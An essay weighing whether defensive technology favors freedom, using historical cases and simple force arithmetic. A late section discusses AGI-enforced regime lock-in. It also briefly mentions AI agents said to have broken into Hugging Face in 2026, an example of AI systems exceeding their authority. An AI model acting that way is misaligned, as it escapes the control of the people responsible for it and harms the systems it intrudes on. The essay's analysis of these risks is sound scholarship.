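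Fugitives used the steppe much as Scott's hill peoples used the mountains. For these fugitives, distance from a government mattered more than ease of defense. Runaway serfs from Russia and Poland-Lithuania joined the Cossacks, who elected their leaders in assemblies on the grasslands north of the Black Sea. They lived with constant raiding in one of the most exposed places in Europe. Their self-government ended in stages as the Russian state grew strong enough to control the land, and Catherine the Great destroyed the Zaporozhian Cossacks' headquarters in 1775.

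Safety from invasion could plausibly make an island freer by reducing its need for an army. The German historian Otto Hintze argued in 1906 that the sea let Britain do without a large standing army, while Prussia, with enemies on several sides, needed one and became more authoritarian. A fleet, unlike an army, is of little use for collecting taxes inland. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 prohibited a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, a rule that would have been much harder to keep in Prussia.

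The sea did not have this effect everywhere. Japan faced no serious foreign invasion for more than two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. From the 1630s the shoguns forbade Japanese people to leave on pain of death and restricted European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. Buterin can reply that Japan lacked the easy trade his ideal requires, but the water that made invasion difficult also made the ban on leaving easier to enforce.

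Ireland is also surrounded by sea, but England conquered it. The sea helps defend a country whose navy controls it, but it also gives that navy a route to attack other countries. British maritime power protected Parliament at home while helping Britain rule India and carry enslaved Africans across the Atlantic.

### Why Europe stayed divided and China united

Cases like these can easily be chosen to suit a conclusion, so studies of whole continents are a useful check. In 1997 the geographer Jared Diamond argued that mountains, forests and jagged coastlines had kept Europe divided, while China's smoother geography had made it easier to unite. This argument is known as the fractured-land hypothesis.

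China is more mountainous than Europe, which is awkward for the claim. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite the economic historian Philip Hoffman, who points out that more than 37 percent of modern China is mountainous, compared with little more than 10 percent of Europe. Even in China proper, the traditional farming region south of the Great Wall and east of Tibet, over 33 percent of the land lies above 1,000 meters, while in Europe about 6 percent does.

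"The Fractured-Land Hypothesis" argues that where mountains are matters more than how much mountainous land there is. The Alps and Pyrenees separate Italy and Spain from France, leaving several regions that can each support a state. China's most rugged land is in the south and west, so it doesn't divide the northern plain, from which rulers could dominate the rest of China.

Suppose the survival rule for the five imaginary units applies to two continents with the same number of mountains. Each continent has a total strength of 100, and mountain barriers multiply a defender's strength by 3. On the first continent, the barriers enclose four regions with a strength of 25 each. All four survive, because an attacker with 25 can't overcome a defense of 75. On the second, the barriers separate a plain with a strength of 70 from three regions with 10 each. Each small region can defend with only 30,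 so the plain absorbs them one after another.

To test the idea, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues divide the world into hexagons, each with data on its terrain, climate and farmland. Simulated states compete for this land, and chance affects when wars begin and who wins. The researchers run the simulation repeatedly to see how often large or small states emerge, without trying to reproduce actual borders. According to a summary quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, the simulation covers 1000 BCE to 1500 CE.

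"The Fractured-Land Hypothesis" finds that topography alone is enough to unite China and keep Europe divided. Differences in land productivity produce the same result without topography, because northern China has one large, fertile core and Europe has nothing comparable. The gap in the pace of unification disappears only when both factors are removed.

This is good evidence that geography affects plurality between units, and it fits premise 2. It is weaker evidence that defense is the reason. In the version of the model with only farmland, China unites because one region has more resources than its rivals, and differences in mountain barriers play no part. That explanation would work at any fixed level of defensive technology. The model is also less accurate for Africa and the Americas, where states grew more slowly than it predicts. The researchers suggest that disease in Africa and the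 slow spread of maize in the Americas may explain this.

They also emphasize that Europe had medium-sized states, whereas Southeast Asia had many tiny and fragile ones, and they don't treat fragmentation itself as the measure of success. Some economic historians think the European arrangement encouraged new ideas because no single ruler could suppress them everywhere. John Locke, for example, could leave England for the Dutch Republic in 1683 and return after the revolution of 1688. Europe's division into separate states gave him some personal independence, but it didn't do the same for millions of serfs in eastern Europe, who couldn't legally leave their villages.

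### Weapons, officials and the size of states

The simulation of fractured land leaves out improvements in military technology, so it doesn't test whether new weapons have the same effects as mountains. Peter Turchin and colleagues included weapons in an earlier simulation, *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), which covers Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. In their model, war favors societies whose members cooperate on a large scale, rugged land makes defense easier, and military technologies such as chariots and cavalry spread outward from the steppe.

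The simulation accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in where large states appeared. Without the spread of military technology, the figure fell to about 16 percent, so terrain explained relatively little on its own. The result also supports part of Buterin's reasoning about danger, because large states formed where mounted warfare put the most pressure on people to unite.

Turchin and a larger group returned to the question in *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022), replacing simulated societies with historical data from Seshat, a database of past societies. They tested seventeen possible causes of growth in social scale, levels of hierarchy and specialized government, comparing more than 100,000 combinations to find which best predicted later changes. The best explanation combined more productive agriculture with new military technologies, especially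 iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE.

Cavalry fits the older theory because it helped conquerors move fast. Iron is more surprising, because it made good weapons available to many more people, its ore being far more common than the copper and tin needed for bronze. Yet the Persian, Roman and Han Chinese empires all grew up after iron had spread. So a cheap, widely available technology can coincide with larger states, perhaps because rulers could arm larger armies too.

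The 2022 study doesn't compare offensive with defensive technology. Its measure of military technology includes weapons, armor and fortifications, which societies tended to acquire together. Military technology as a whole was associated with greater scale and hierarchy, but fortifications could still have slowed that trend. The study doesn't settle whether they did, which is the more important question for d/acc.

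To build an empire, a state must also keep what it conquers. The political scientist Stuart Kaufman, in *The Fragmentation and Consolidation of International Systems* (1997), studied the ancient Middle East to explain why systems of states sometimes merge into empires and sometimes break up. He gives weight to the struggle for security, economic ties, people's ideas about which political unit they belong to, and rulers' ability to administer what they win.

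Assyria's conquests became more permanent when it improved its administration, even against people whose walls and weapons hadn't changed. Its kings had long raided neighbors and demanded tribute, but tributaries often rebelled once the army went home. In the eighth century BCE, Tiglath-Pileser III turned more of the conquered lands into provinces under his own governors and deported many of their inhabitants. Military technology alone doesn't explain this change. Administration mattered in Zomia too, where sending tax collectors into the mountains was expensive.

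### From independence to democracy

None of these large studies measures democracy or personal freedom. Terrain studies that come closer to measuring them support Buterin's claim less consistently.

*Ruggedness* (2012), by the economists Nathan Nunn and Diego Puga, provides some of the best evidence that terrain can protect people from capture. It compares incomes in 170 countries. Outside Africa, rugged countries tend to be poorer, since steep land is hard to farm and expensive to cross. In Africa, ruggedness has a benefit that offsets this disadvantage, which Nunn and Puga trace to the slave trades between 1400 and 1900. People in rugged areas could hide from raiders or fight them off more easily, so fewer were enslaved. The terrain protected their personal independence, but the study doesn't show that the communities it sheltered were democratic.

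Mountains can also protect rebels from their own government. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), Fearon and David Laitin studied 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. They estimate that an otherwise typical country with no mountains has a 6.5 percent chance of a civil war starting in a given decade, compared with about 13 percent if half the country is mountainous. Rebels who can hold out in the hills limit a ruler's power, but this may lead to a long war or rule by local warlords rather than a freer government.

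The link with democracy looks stronger for maritime countries. John Gerring and colleagues argue in *The Deep Roots of Modern Democracy* (2022) that places with good access to natural harbors tended to become more democratic. But harbors bring trade, migrants and foreign ideas, and they also let in enemy ships. The finding therefore fits the easy-trade half of Buterin's ideal but provides much less evidence about whether difficult invasion helps.

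Individual countries show no obvious link between mountains and pluralism. More than 90 percent of Tajikistan is mountainous, and Emomali Rahmon has been in power since 1992. North Korea is also mountainous, as was Hoxha's Albania. Denmark, whose highest natural point is about 171 meters above sea level, is one of the world's most secure democracies, although Germany occupied it within hours in 1940. These few examples are consistent with a modest average effect, but not with a link strong enough to call "inherent."

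| Evidence | Plurality between units | Plurality within units | Personal independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Supports the claim | Mixed, with voting citizens and voteless subjects | Mixed |
| Zomia | Supports the claim | Mixed | Supports it for people who could flee |
| Steppe | Supports the claim during great conquests | Against it in the case of the Cossacks | Against it for runaway serfs |
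| Islands | Mixed, since navies can conquer them | Supports it in Britain, not in Japan | Mixed |
| Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues | Supports a role for geography | Not tested | Not tested |
| Turchin and colleagues (2013 and 2022) | Military technology went with larger states | The 2022 study found more hierarchy but didn't measure freedom | Not tested |
| Kaufman | Administration matters as well as arms | Not tested | Not tested |
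| Nunn and Puga | Not tested | Not tested | Supports it under slave raiding |
| Fearon and Laitin | Not tested | Mountains shelter rebels, with more civil war | Not tested |
| Gerring and colleagues | Not tested | Harbors go with democracy, perhaps through trade | Not tested |

The record is also consistent with a rival theory in which danger helps produce representative government. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues mention research suggesting that China had too few wars between states for such government to develop. European kings who needed money for war had to bargain with the people who could provide it. Charles I of England governed without Parliament from 1629 to 1640, mostly at peace. The sea had kept England safe enough that he had no large standing army to force people to pay, which fits Hintze's theory, but he had to recall Parliament and bargain only when he needed money for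 a land war against the Scots.

If this account is right, perfect safety could weaken one pressure on a ruler to share power. The safest conclusion about premise 4 is that freedom from invasion removes one excuse for despotism and one reason to consult taxpayers. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the ruler already has an army or a source of money other than taxpayers.

Several other factors make it harder to tell how much the barriers themselves contributed. Mountain communities were often poor, so there was less to steal and less wealth for one family to accumulate. They were far from capitals, which limited what a king could do there even in peacetime. Some had valuable trade routes, such as the Gotthard, that gave outsiders a reason to bargain with them. Mountains also hinder administration as well as invasion. Any of these effects may explain why a mountain village was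 free, and a new defensive weapon would reproduce only the difficulty of invasion.

### What a technology does differently

A mountain obstructs almost everyone who comes from outside the valley, including the village's own king, but a technology can be more selective. An air defense system may stop a foreign bomber without making it any harder for the government to find a dissident. To protect personal independence as Zomia's terrain did, a technology would have to hinder rulers as well as invaders. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, comes much closer to this than air defense does, because it protects conversations from both foreign spies and the local police.

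Technology can also spread to an opponent, unlike the Alps that protected Switzerland. Findlay describes how steppe nomads adopted iron weapons after contact with China, while the Chinese depended on the nomads for cavalry horses and techniques for riding and training them. Germanic peoples learned from Rome, partly by serving in its armies. Each transfer changed how much territory the Chinese or Roman empire could hold.

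Whoever has a technology can keep it from others until they catch up. Findlay counts long monopolies of bronze or iron weapons, chariots and firearms among the major causes of conquest and empire. A monopoly on a defensive technology is less directly threatening, but it can have a similar effect if it makes its owner safe from retaliation. Examples from terrain don't help with this problem because nobody can monopolize mountains, although a government can fortify the passes.

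Defenses also differ in how long they last. The Swiss had centuries to build assemblies and alliances behind the same mountains, whereas a software defense may last only until somebody finds a flaw. Institutions that need generations of safety may not grow during a five-year technical advantage unless defenders keep renewing it.

But technology can protect places that geography left exposed, and this is the real attraction of d/acc. When a French army invaded the Dutch Republic in 1672, the Dutch opened sluices and cut dikes to flood a belt of farmland with water too deep to march through and too shallow for most ships. The flood stopped the French short of Amsterdam and helped preserve the republic. It also left Utrecht and other areas on the French side of the water and ruined farmers' fields.

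The flooding began in June. By early July, in the panic over the invasion, Holland and Zeeland had made William of Orange stadtholder. This was the republic's leading executive and military office, and Holland had left it vacant for more than twenty years. In August a mob in The Hague killed Johan de Witt, who had led the government without a stadtholder. The republic still had its provincial assemblies, but William remained stadtholder for the rest of his life, long after the French had left.

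## The objection that defense entrenches whoever holds power

The entrenchment objection begins with the premise that defensive technology helps whoever already holds a position. The water that stopped Louis XIV short of Amsterdam, for example, would have stopped a rebel army from Utrecht just as well. The objection also assumes that rulers hold positions such as the capital, the treasury and the barracks, that a dominant state holds the land it has conquered, and that anyone who wants to remove a ruler or win back conquered land has to attack these positions. If these premises are right, better defenses make bad rulers and dominant states harder to remove.

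Defense favors whoever already holds the thing in dispute. This is nearly true by definition, because the offense-defense balance compares how hard it is to take something with how hard it is to keep it. But removing a ruler doesn't always require an attack, since voters in many countries do it with ballots. And although rulers are holders, they aren't the only ones, so who counts as the attacker depends on what the two sides are fighting over. A ruler holds the palace, but farmers hold their grain and printers hold their presses, and a government that tries to seize the grain or the presses is the attacker.

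### The arithmetic of removal

The same high multiplier that protected the smallest of the five imaginary units from the largest also protects the largest from the rest. Suppose the unit of 40 dominates the other four, which have 60 between them, and they combine to overthrow it. At a multiplier of 1 they succeed. At 1.5 the two sides are even, and at 3 the four would need more than 120, over twice what they have.

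The same calculation works inside a country. Suppose there are 100 units of force, and the ruler's guard has 20 of them. At a multiplier of 3, the guard defends with 60 and falls if everyone else attacks together with 80. At 5, it defends with 100 and holds. In general, a group with a share s of the total force can hold out against everyone else if

k × s ≥ 1 − s, or s ≥ 1 / (k + 1),

where k is the multiplier. The smallest secure group shrinks quickly as the multiplier rises.

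| Multiplier | Smallest share that can hold out against everyone else | How much of the other 80 must join to defeat a guard of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Just over a quarter |
| 2 | 33% | Just over half |
| 3 | 25% | Just over three-quarters |
| 5 | 17% | All of it would not be enough |
| 9 | 10% | All of it would not be enough |

No revolt includes everybody, so the ruler may be safe in practice at a multiplier of 2 or 3.

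A village of 20 facing a state of 80 falls at a defensive advantage of 3 and holds at 5, just as the guard did. The formula applies equally to a palace and a village, so both Buterin and his critics can use it.

The village wants to be left alone, but a ruler who can't collect taxes or arrest opponents governs little beyond the palace. Suppose a ruler's guard has a strength of 20, each of sixteen villages has a strength of 5, and defending multiplies strength by 5. The villages' combined strength of 80 isn't enough to take the palace, which defends with 100, and the guard can't take a village, which defends with 25. The ruler is therefore safe from removal but can't force the villages to obey him.

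If the other 80 units of force belong to eighty separate households, each household defends with only 5, and the guard can subdue them one at a time. The ruler gets the same result if the villages stay together but he keeps the defensive technology to himself, since each village then defends with its original 5. So better defenses can free people or entrench their ruler, depending on whether the subjects also have them and can defend themselves in large enough groups.

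The multiplier also doesn't protect the ruler from his own guard. If four of its twenty members change sides at a multiplier of 5, the remaining sixteen have the strength of 80 against 84 attackers, and the palace falls. A small guard is easier to pay than a large one, but each defection weakens it more.

### Citadels and castles

In Book VII of the *Politics*, Aristotle writes that a citadel, a fortified height inside a city, suits oligarchy and monarchy, while level ground suits democracy and a number of strong places suits aristocracy. He doesn't explain why, but a possible reason is that a single stronghold lets one man or a small clique hold out against everyone else, several strongholds let leading families check one another, and level ground gives no citizen a wall to retreat behind.

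He still thinks a free city should have defenses. He rejects the old idea that brave cities need no walls, pointing to how good siege engines have become. He adds that walls give people a choice, since they can still go out to fight. He also recommends leaving some of the streets irregular because foreign soldiers get lost in them. Unlike the citadel, which can protect some citizens from the rest, the city wall and the crooked streets protect all the citizens from outsiders.

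In *The Prince*, written in 1513, Machiavelli advises a prince who fears his people more than foreigners to build fortresses, and a prince who fears foreigners more to do without them. His example is Caterina Sforza of Forlì. When conspirators killed her husband in 1488, she took refuge in the fortress and held out until help came from Milan. But when Cesare Borgia attacked eleven years later, the townspeople sided with him, and the fortress fell. Machiavelli concludes that a prince's best fortress is to avoid being hated by his people. In the *Discourses on Livy*, he adds that fortresses do harm because a prince who feels safe behind walls treats his subjects worse.

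After an imperial army restored the Medici family to power in Florence, Alessandro de' Medici began building the Fortezza da Basso in 1534 to keep the city under control. Filippo Strozzi, a banker who had helped pay for the fortress, turned against the Medici and died a prisoner inside it. The fortress didn't protect Alessandro from his cousin Lorenzino, who lured him to a private room and murdered him in 1537, but the family kept power for another two centuries.

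Andreski took the opposite view of internal control in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He argued that a government controls its territory more tightly when attack is stronger than defense, because its army can quickly take the strongholds of disobedient governors and local lords. When defense is stronger, those governors and lords can defy the government from behind their walls. This supports Buterin's view, since it implies that strong defense limits central power.

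The two views are compatible because Andreski considers a government attacking a rebel's castle, while Machiavelli considers a prince sheltering in his own. Medieval castles protected both rebels and rulers, sometimes in the same country.

After 1066 the Normans built castles all over England to hold down the people they had conquered. The twelfth-century monk Orderic Vitalis blamed the weakness of English resistance partly on how few castles the English had. Castles let the Normans occupy the country with fewer soldiers because walls multiply a garrison's strength. If a district rebels with a strength of 25, a garrison in the open needs a strength of 25 to hold out, but a garrison behind walls that multiply its strength by 5 needs only 5. At Caernarfon, which Edward I had built to control north Wales, about thirty men held the castle against the Welsh and their French allies in 1403 and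 1404.

Castles also made barons more independent of the king, but they gave barons more power over villagers. In 1215, after King John agreed to Magna Carta and then had the pope annul it, rebel barons held Rochester Castle against him for seven weeks. John had to dig a tunnel under the keep and burn its props. During the civil war of the previous century, a chronicler at Peterborough complained that powerful men forced the poor to build their castles and then filled the castles with wicked men.

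Rulers often tried to strengthen their own defenses and take away everyone else's. In 1626 the French crown ordered the destruction of fortifications that were not on the frontier, which deprived nobles and towns of places to resist the crown. After Marseille defied Louis XIV, he built a fort at the mouth of its harbor with guns that could fire on the town.

Ordinary people can sometimes improvise a defense against their government. In 1830 and again in February 1848, Parisians built barricades across narrow streets, which forced the government to attack, and each time the king fell within days. The barricades of June 1848 failed because the army stayed loyal to the government and brought artillery. Georges-Eugène Haussmann later rebuilt the city under Napoleon III, with wide boulevards that were harder to block and easier for troops to use.

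### Kings who could lose a war and keep the throne

Strong defenses can also protect rulers from the consequences of their own wars, according to Fearon's study of Europe since 1648. He applied his test of how long and how decisive wars were to Levy's data for 1648 to 1789 and 1815 to 1913, leaving out the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
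| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of a war involving a great power | 4 years | 0.8 years |
| Median battle deaths in such a war | 23,500 | 5,800 |

By this measure, defense was much stronger in the earlier period. Military historians agree, citing mainly how common sieges were. Engineers such as Sébastien de Vauban, who worked for Louis XIV, had improved fortresses so much that a general could spend a whole campaign taking one or two. If he went around them, he exposed his supply lines. Frederick the Great complained that even a very successful prince could expect to gain only a small frontier city, or some land whose revenue wouldn't cover the interest on the cost of the war.

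The result surprised scholars who thought easy conquest causes war, because great powers fought one another less than a third as often after 1815. Fearon suggests that strong offense also makes the outcome of a war more extreme. The loser may lose everything, so a ruler who wants to stay in power has more reason to avoid fighting.

He illustrates this with a ruler who values a share x of the region's territory at √x, so losing his last province would hurt more than gaining another would help. If war can bring only total victory or total defeat, with equal chances, its expected value is 0.5, the same as having 25 percent of the region for certain. If victory, defeat and a stalemate that leaves him half the region are equally likely, the expected value rises to 0.57, the same as a certain 32 percent. Two such rulers would prefer any division between 25–75 and 75–25 to the all-or-nothing war,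 but only a division between 32–68 and 68–32 to the war that could end in stalemate. Fearon expects war to be more likely when fewer settlements are acceptable to both sides.

Before the French Revolution, he writes, no great-power monarch lost his throne to an enemy or to a domestic reaction after a war, and the loser's worst problem was debt. This is slightly overstated. Ottoman soldiers deposed Sultan Mehmed IV in 1687 after a heavy defeat in Hungary, and a year later William of Orange drove James II from England with an invasion that met little resistance. Debt could also eventually topple a monarch. Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General in 1789 because his government was running out of money, partly because it had paid for a war in America.

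Even so, defeat was more dangerous for rulers later on. Napoleon III lost his throne two days after the Prussians captured him in 1870. Fearon cites a study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which 29.5 percent of regimes that lost a war between 1815 and 1975 fell violently during the war or within three years of its end. The figure was 44 percent for losing regimes that had started the war.

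Strong defenses at home can also make it safer to attack people elsewhere. Fearon notes that Britain fought nineteen wars between 1815 and 1980 and France twenty-two, while Germany, whose borders had poor natural defenses, fought fewer than half as many as either. Many of the British and French wars were on the edges of their empires, where defeat would not bring an enemy army to London or Paris.

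Fearon's findings therefore support part of the objection. Strong defense let kings use their subjects' lives and taxes to fight wars that put the kings themselves in little danger. It also helped small countries survive, as premise 2 predicts. The Holy Roman Empire alone contained some 300 territories, but most of their inhabitants had no say in who ruled.

The evidence that defense was the cause is weaker. Fearon thinks ideas about legitimacy changed at the same time. Once the Revolution had discredited the divine right of kings, rulers had to justify their wars to the people who fought and paid for them, and this might explain much of the later danger by itself. He also thinks diplomacy and other causes usually matter more than conventional military technology. The later period had only four great-power wars, so even a few unusual cases could change the comparison.

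### When the guard cannot change sides

Every ruler in history has depended on people who could desert and would eventually die. Some writers on advanced AI worry that future rulers will not have this problem. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. They call a feature of the world locked in when many long-run outcomes were possible before a certain time but only a few remain likely after it.

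The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. He describes a government that trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution and gives it authority over military and police robots. These robots also prevent anyone from building robots with other loyalties. The government stores copies of the AGI in several places in case an enemy destroys one, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted from their purpose.

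He compares this to Americans being able to ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant, instead of having to rely on the Supreme Court. He also imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. In the earlier calculation, there would then never be four guards out of twenty willing to change sides.

Such a regime might still fall to a foreign army. Forethought lists conquest among the main causes of political change in history, and MacAskill points out that lasting defense-dominance could end it. A country that had used AI to secure its regime against its own subjects could then keep that regime for as long as it held its share of world power.

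MacAskill does not say that this would be bad overall. He presents a world of many secure countries as the alternative to a world under a single power, which he thinks would be especially dangerous. He also thinks very rapid AI progress would probably make one country or alliance far stronger than the rest. If he is right, defensive technology could prevent a worldwide lock-in, even as it protects some national ones.

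The argument depends on AI that obeys its instructions perfectly for centuries. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 fell far short of that. A ruler who relied on similar systems would replace human guards who might betray him with artificial ones he understood less well. Still, he might not need perfect obedience if the AI only had to keep him in power until his engineers built something better.

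### Buterin's exception for castles

Buterin anticipates part of the objection in *d/acc*, where he says he wants the kind of defense found in Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". If he means to exclude every defense that concentrates power, then d/acc can't entrench rulers, but only by definition. Castles made defense easier for roughly 500 years, and anyone who claims that easy defense favors freedom still has to explain why they strengthened lords.

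Buterin also describes a rival to his own program, an approach that speeds up defense without regard to decentralization. He evidently accepts that a society can have strong defenses and concentrated power at the same time. So the "inherent tie" can mean at most that free institutions need easy defense, since easy defense does not always produce them. That claim is reasonable, and Buterin's wording allows it. But a dictatorship also needs to survive its enemies, so the claim gives no reason to expect easy defense to help free governments more than dictatorships.

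*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), a sympathetic forum response, treats the program as a preference on two separate scales. One runs from offense to defense, and the other from technologies that only a big group can deploy to those that a small group can. Separating them helps show what is wrong with castles but doesn't quite exclude them, because thirty men could hold Caernarfon, which makes it a defensive technology in the hands of a small group. The important question is whether the people under the ruler's control can get the technology, and Welsh farmers could not afford castles.

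With that correction, defense is part of the cause after all. Without a defensive advantage, each of the sixteen villages has a strength of 5 against the guard's 20, so dividing the country's force among them does little to protect them. A defensive multiplier of 5 lets them refuse to obey. Easy defense also achieves little here without dispersed force. Buterin could therefore drop the word "inherent" and claim that easy defense makes people freer if they have it themselves and their rulers can't take it away.

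This version can be tested before anyone knows how a technology will turn out, unlike a rule that just excludes the bad cases. The questions are what the technology costs, who has to approve its use, and whether it works against the local government. Encrypted messaging does well on all three. Dictators and their secret police can use it too, but they could already protect their communications, so their opponents probably gain more.

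### Many rulers or one conqueror

Even if strong defense entrenches rulers, it may be better to have many of them than one. Suppose each ruler has a 30 percent chance of governing tolerably. If one ruler controls the world, there is a 70 percent chance that nobody has a tolerable government. If ten rulers each control a tenth of the world, and their chances of governing tolerably are independent, the chance that nobody has a tolerable government is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent.

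But on average 70 percent of people still live under bad rulers in both cases. The gain is that some countries almost certainly have good governments, but people elsewhere benefit only if they can move to those countries or make their own more like them. Forethought raises the possibility that countries could use AI to enforce permanent treaties with one another, which would reduce this benefit. MacAskill thinks both sides would probably want some AI-enforced treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid the damage of war or economic conflict. Ten dictators could also use such a treaty to return each other's refugees.

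MacAskill also argues that people who fight their way to control of the world are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a world dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees. National dictators raise both concerns too, but they have to deal with foreign governments, and their subjects can sometimes compare their lives with those of people abroad.

The difficult cases are conquests that removed a terrible ruler. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in less than four years, until a Vietnamese invasion drove them from the capital in January 1979. Tanzania's army overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda a few months later. If one Cambodian soldier had been able to hold off three Vietnamese, Pol Pot might have stayed in power. Vietnam invaded mainly for its own security and kept troops in Cambodia for ten years, but most Cambodians were better off than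 under the Khmer Rouge.

Such rescues are rare, and where they are easy, a strong country can also easily conquer a decent neighbor. Most people, most of the time, are probably safer with many secure governments. This is a reason to value plurality between countries for its own sake, but it doesn't show that plurality within them will follow.

### Whether defensive advantages fade

Defensive advantages have always been temporary so far. Cannon overcame castles and tanks overcame trenches. This gives some hope that no ruler will stay behind a superior defense forever, though an advantage can last several centuries, and the people a defense oppressed often don't benefit when it fails. Siege guns were expensive, so mostly kings bought them. In 1449 and 1450, Charles VII of France retook Normandy from the English in about a year, partly because his artillery led many fortified towns and castles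 to surrender quickly. The same guns made it harder for his own nobles to defy him, as Andreski would have predicted, and French peasants went from one strong master to another.

Forethought also gives reasons why future advantages might not fade. Defenses fail when somebody invents a new way to attack, and a civilization that had discovered nearly everything would have few new attacks left to invent. MacAskill thinks space settlement might make the problem permanent if a defended star system turns out to be extremely hard to take, because the first distribution of stars could then last indefinitely. If stars went to whoever reached them first, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would stay dominant. If stars were auctioned, the richest groups would. He admits that this sounds like science fiction but thinks it could become possible soon after a rapid advance in AI.

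A ruler may not need a permanent advantage at the outset. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government secure for ten years uses that time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. How well this works depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one period to the next. If it stays at 10 percent per period, the government has about a 48 percent chance of surviving the first seven periods, which total 1,270 years. If it starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the chance of surviving all of them stays above 81 percent, however many there are. The ruler therefore has to keep reducing the danger faster than new dangers appear, which no government has yet managed for long.

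Buterin cannot easily argue that defensive advantages fade, because d/acc aims to keep defense ahead of offense. The more his program succeeds, the less hope people living under a well-defended tyrant have that a new weapon will bring the tyrant down. If defenses fade quickly, the free communities that depend on them are also in danger.

### Spreading power on purpose

"Balance of Power", Buterin's essay from the end of 2025, answers the objection better than his remark about castles does, because it treats concentrated power as a separate problem. According to Binance, he starts from the fear of dominant institutions and considers governments uniquely dangerous, since they can ruin a person far more thoroughly than a company can. He argues that growing scale has outrun the natural limits that used to keep power in check, so people now have to spread power deliberately. This is a significant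 change from the inherent tie between defense and decentralization that he claimed in January, because if easy defense reliably dispersed power, nobody would need to do it deliberately.

ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Buterin wants every serious project to have a business model and a "decentralization model", a plan for preventing power from concentrating inside the project. His example is Lido, a service that pools people's ether, the currency of Ethereum, and uses it to help run the network. Lido controls 24 percent of the ether committed for this purpose. Anyone with more than a third could stop the network from confirming transactions as final, so a single company with Lido's share would need only about ten percentage points more. Buterin thinks Lido is not a threat, because many independent operators run its machines and its token holders vote on how to govern it.

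The example addresses the most relevant part of the objection, since Lido's power depends on how control is divided inside it as well as on its size. But holders vote in proportion to their tokens, so a few rich holders could still strongly influence many independent operators. Someone also has to want the power divided. Lido's founders could divide it when they designed the service, and a government can force a company to share some of its power. A dictator with a loyal guard has no reason to divide his power, and if his country has good defenses, nobody abroad can easily force him to.

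People who distrust Lido can also withdraw their ether and use another service, whereas a dictator's subjects often cannot leave.

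## Whether checking a ruler requires the power to attack

Locks, walls and encryption help people keep what they have. A rival theory holds that these aren't enough to check a ruler, because rulers respect only people who can hurt them. If the theory is right, d/acc speeds up the wrong kind of technology, and may even make rulers worse by protecting them from their subjects. Some good historical examples support the theory. But authoritarian rulers usually lose power because their own officers, officials or colleagues turn against them, and armed citizens matter less than the theory suggests.

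### Orwell on rifles and bombers

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell complained that newspapers had hardly asked how difficult the bomb was to make. He thought this was the urgent question because he believed that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers "inherently tyrannical" and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades "inherently democratic". He added that a simple weapon helps the weak as long as nobody can counter it.

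His best example was the flintlock musket, which worked fairly well and could be made almost anywhere. He thought this combination had made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could move it easily. After that, he argued, every military invention favored the state over the individual and industrial countries over poor ones. He counted five states able to fight a major war in 1939 and only three in 1945.

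Orwell's list of peoples who fought for their independence with rifles includes the Boers, Bulgars, Moroccans and Abyssinians. Independence preserves a plurality of states, but his rule is about despotism, which concerns how each state is governed. The Abyssinians, now usually called Ethiopians, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, largely with imported rifles. Their emperor, Menelik II, also used rifles from the same suppliers to conquer peoples to his south. Ethiopia stayed independent, but its peasants still had no say in who ruled them.

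The American historian Carroll Quigley developed a similar idea at much greater length. In *Tragedy and Hope* (1966) he distinguished amateur weapons, which are cheap and easy to use, from specialist weapons, which are expensive or take years of training. With amateur weapons, a majority can force a minority to give way, which makes majority rule more likely. A minority with specialist weapons, such as a medieval knight's horse and armor, can force everyone else to obey. His *Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, published posthumously in 1983, applied the distinction to much of ancient and medieval history. Quigley treated the balance between offense and defense separately and connected it mainly with the size of political units.

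His distinction helps answer an objection to the theory. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a recent essay that defends a version of it, points out that longbows, pikes and guns had clearly ended the dominance of armored horsemen by about 1500, and asks why democracy didn't follow. Quigley thought early firearms were too expensive and hard to use, and that good guns became cheap enough for citizens to match professional soldiers only after 1800. He gives the price of a Colt revolver around 1840 as $27.

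This doesn't explain what happened when the weak did win. Zhu Yuanzhang, born into a poor peasant family, joined a rebellion against China's Mongol rulers and in 1368 made himself the first emperor of the Ming dynasty. His followers had shown that peasants could destroy a government, but he ruled as an autocrat. Owning guns doesn't reliably make people free today, either. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated in 2018 that civilians in Yemen had about 53 firearms per 100 people, compared with 0.3 in Japan.

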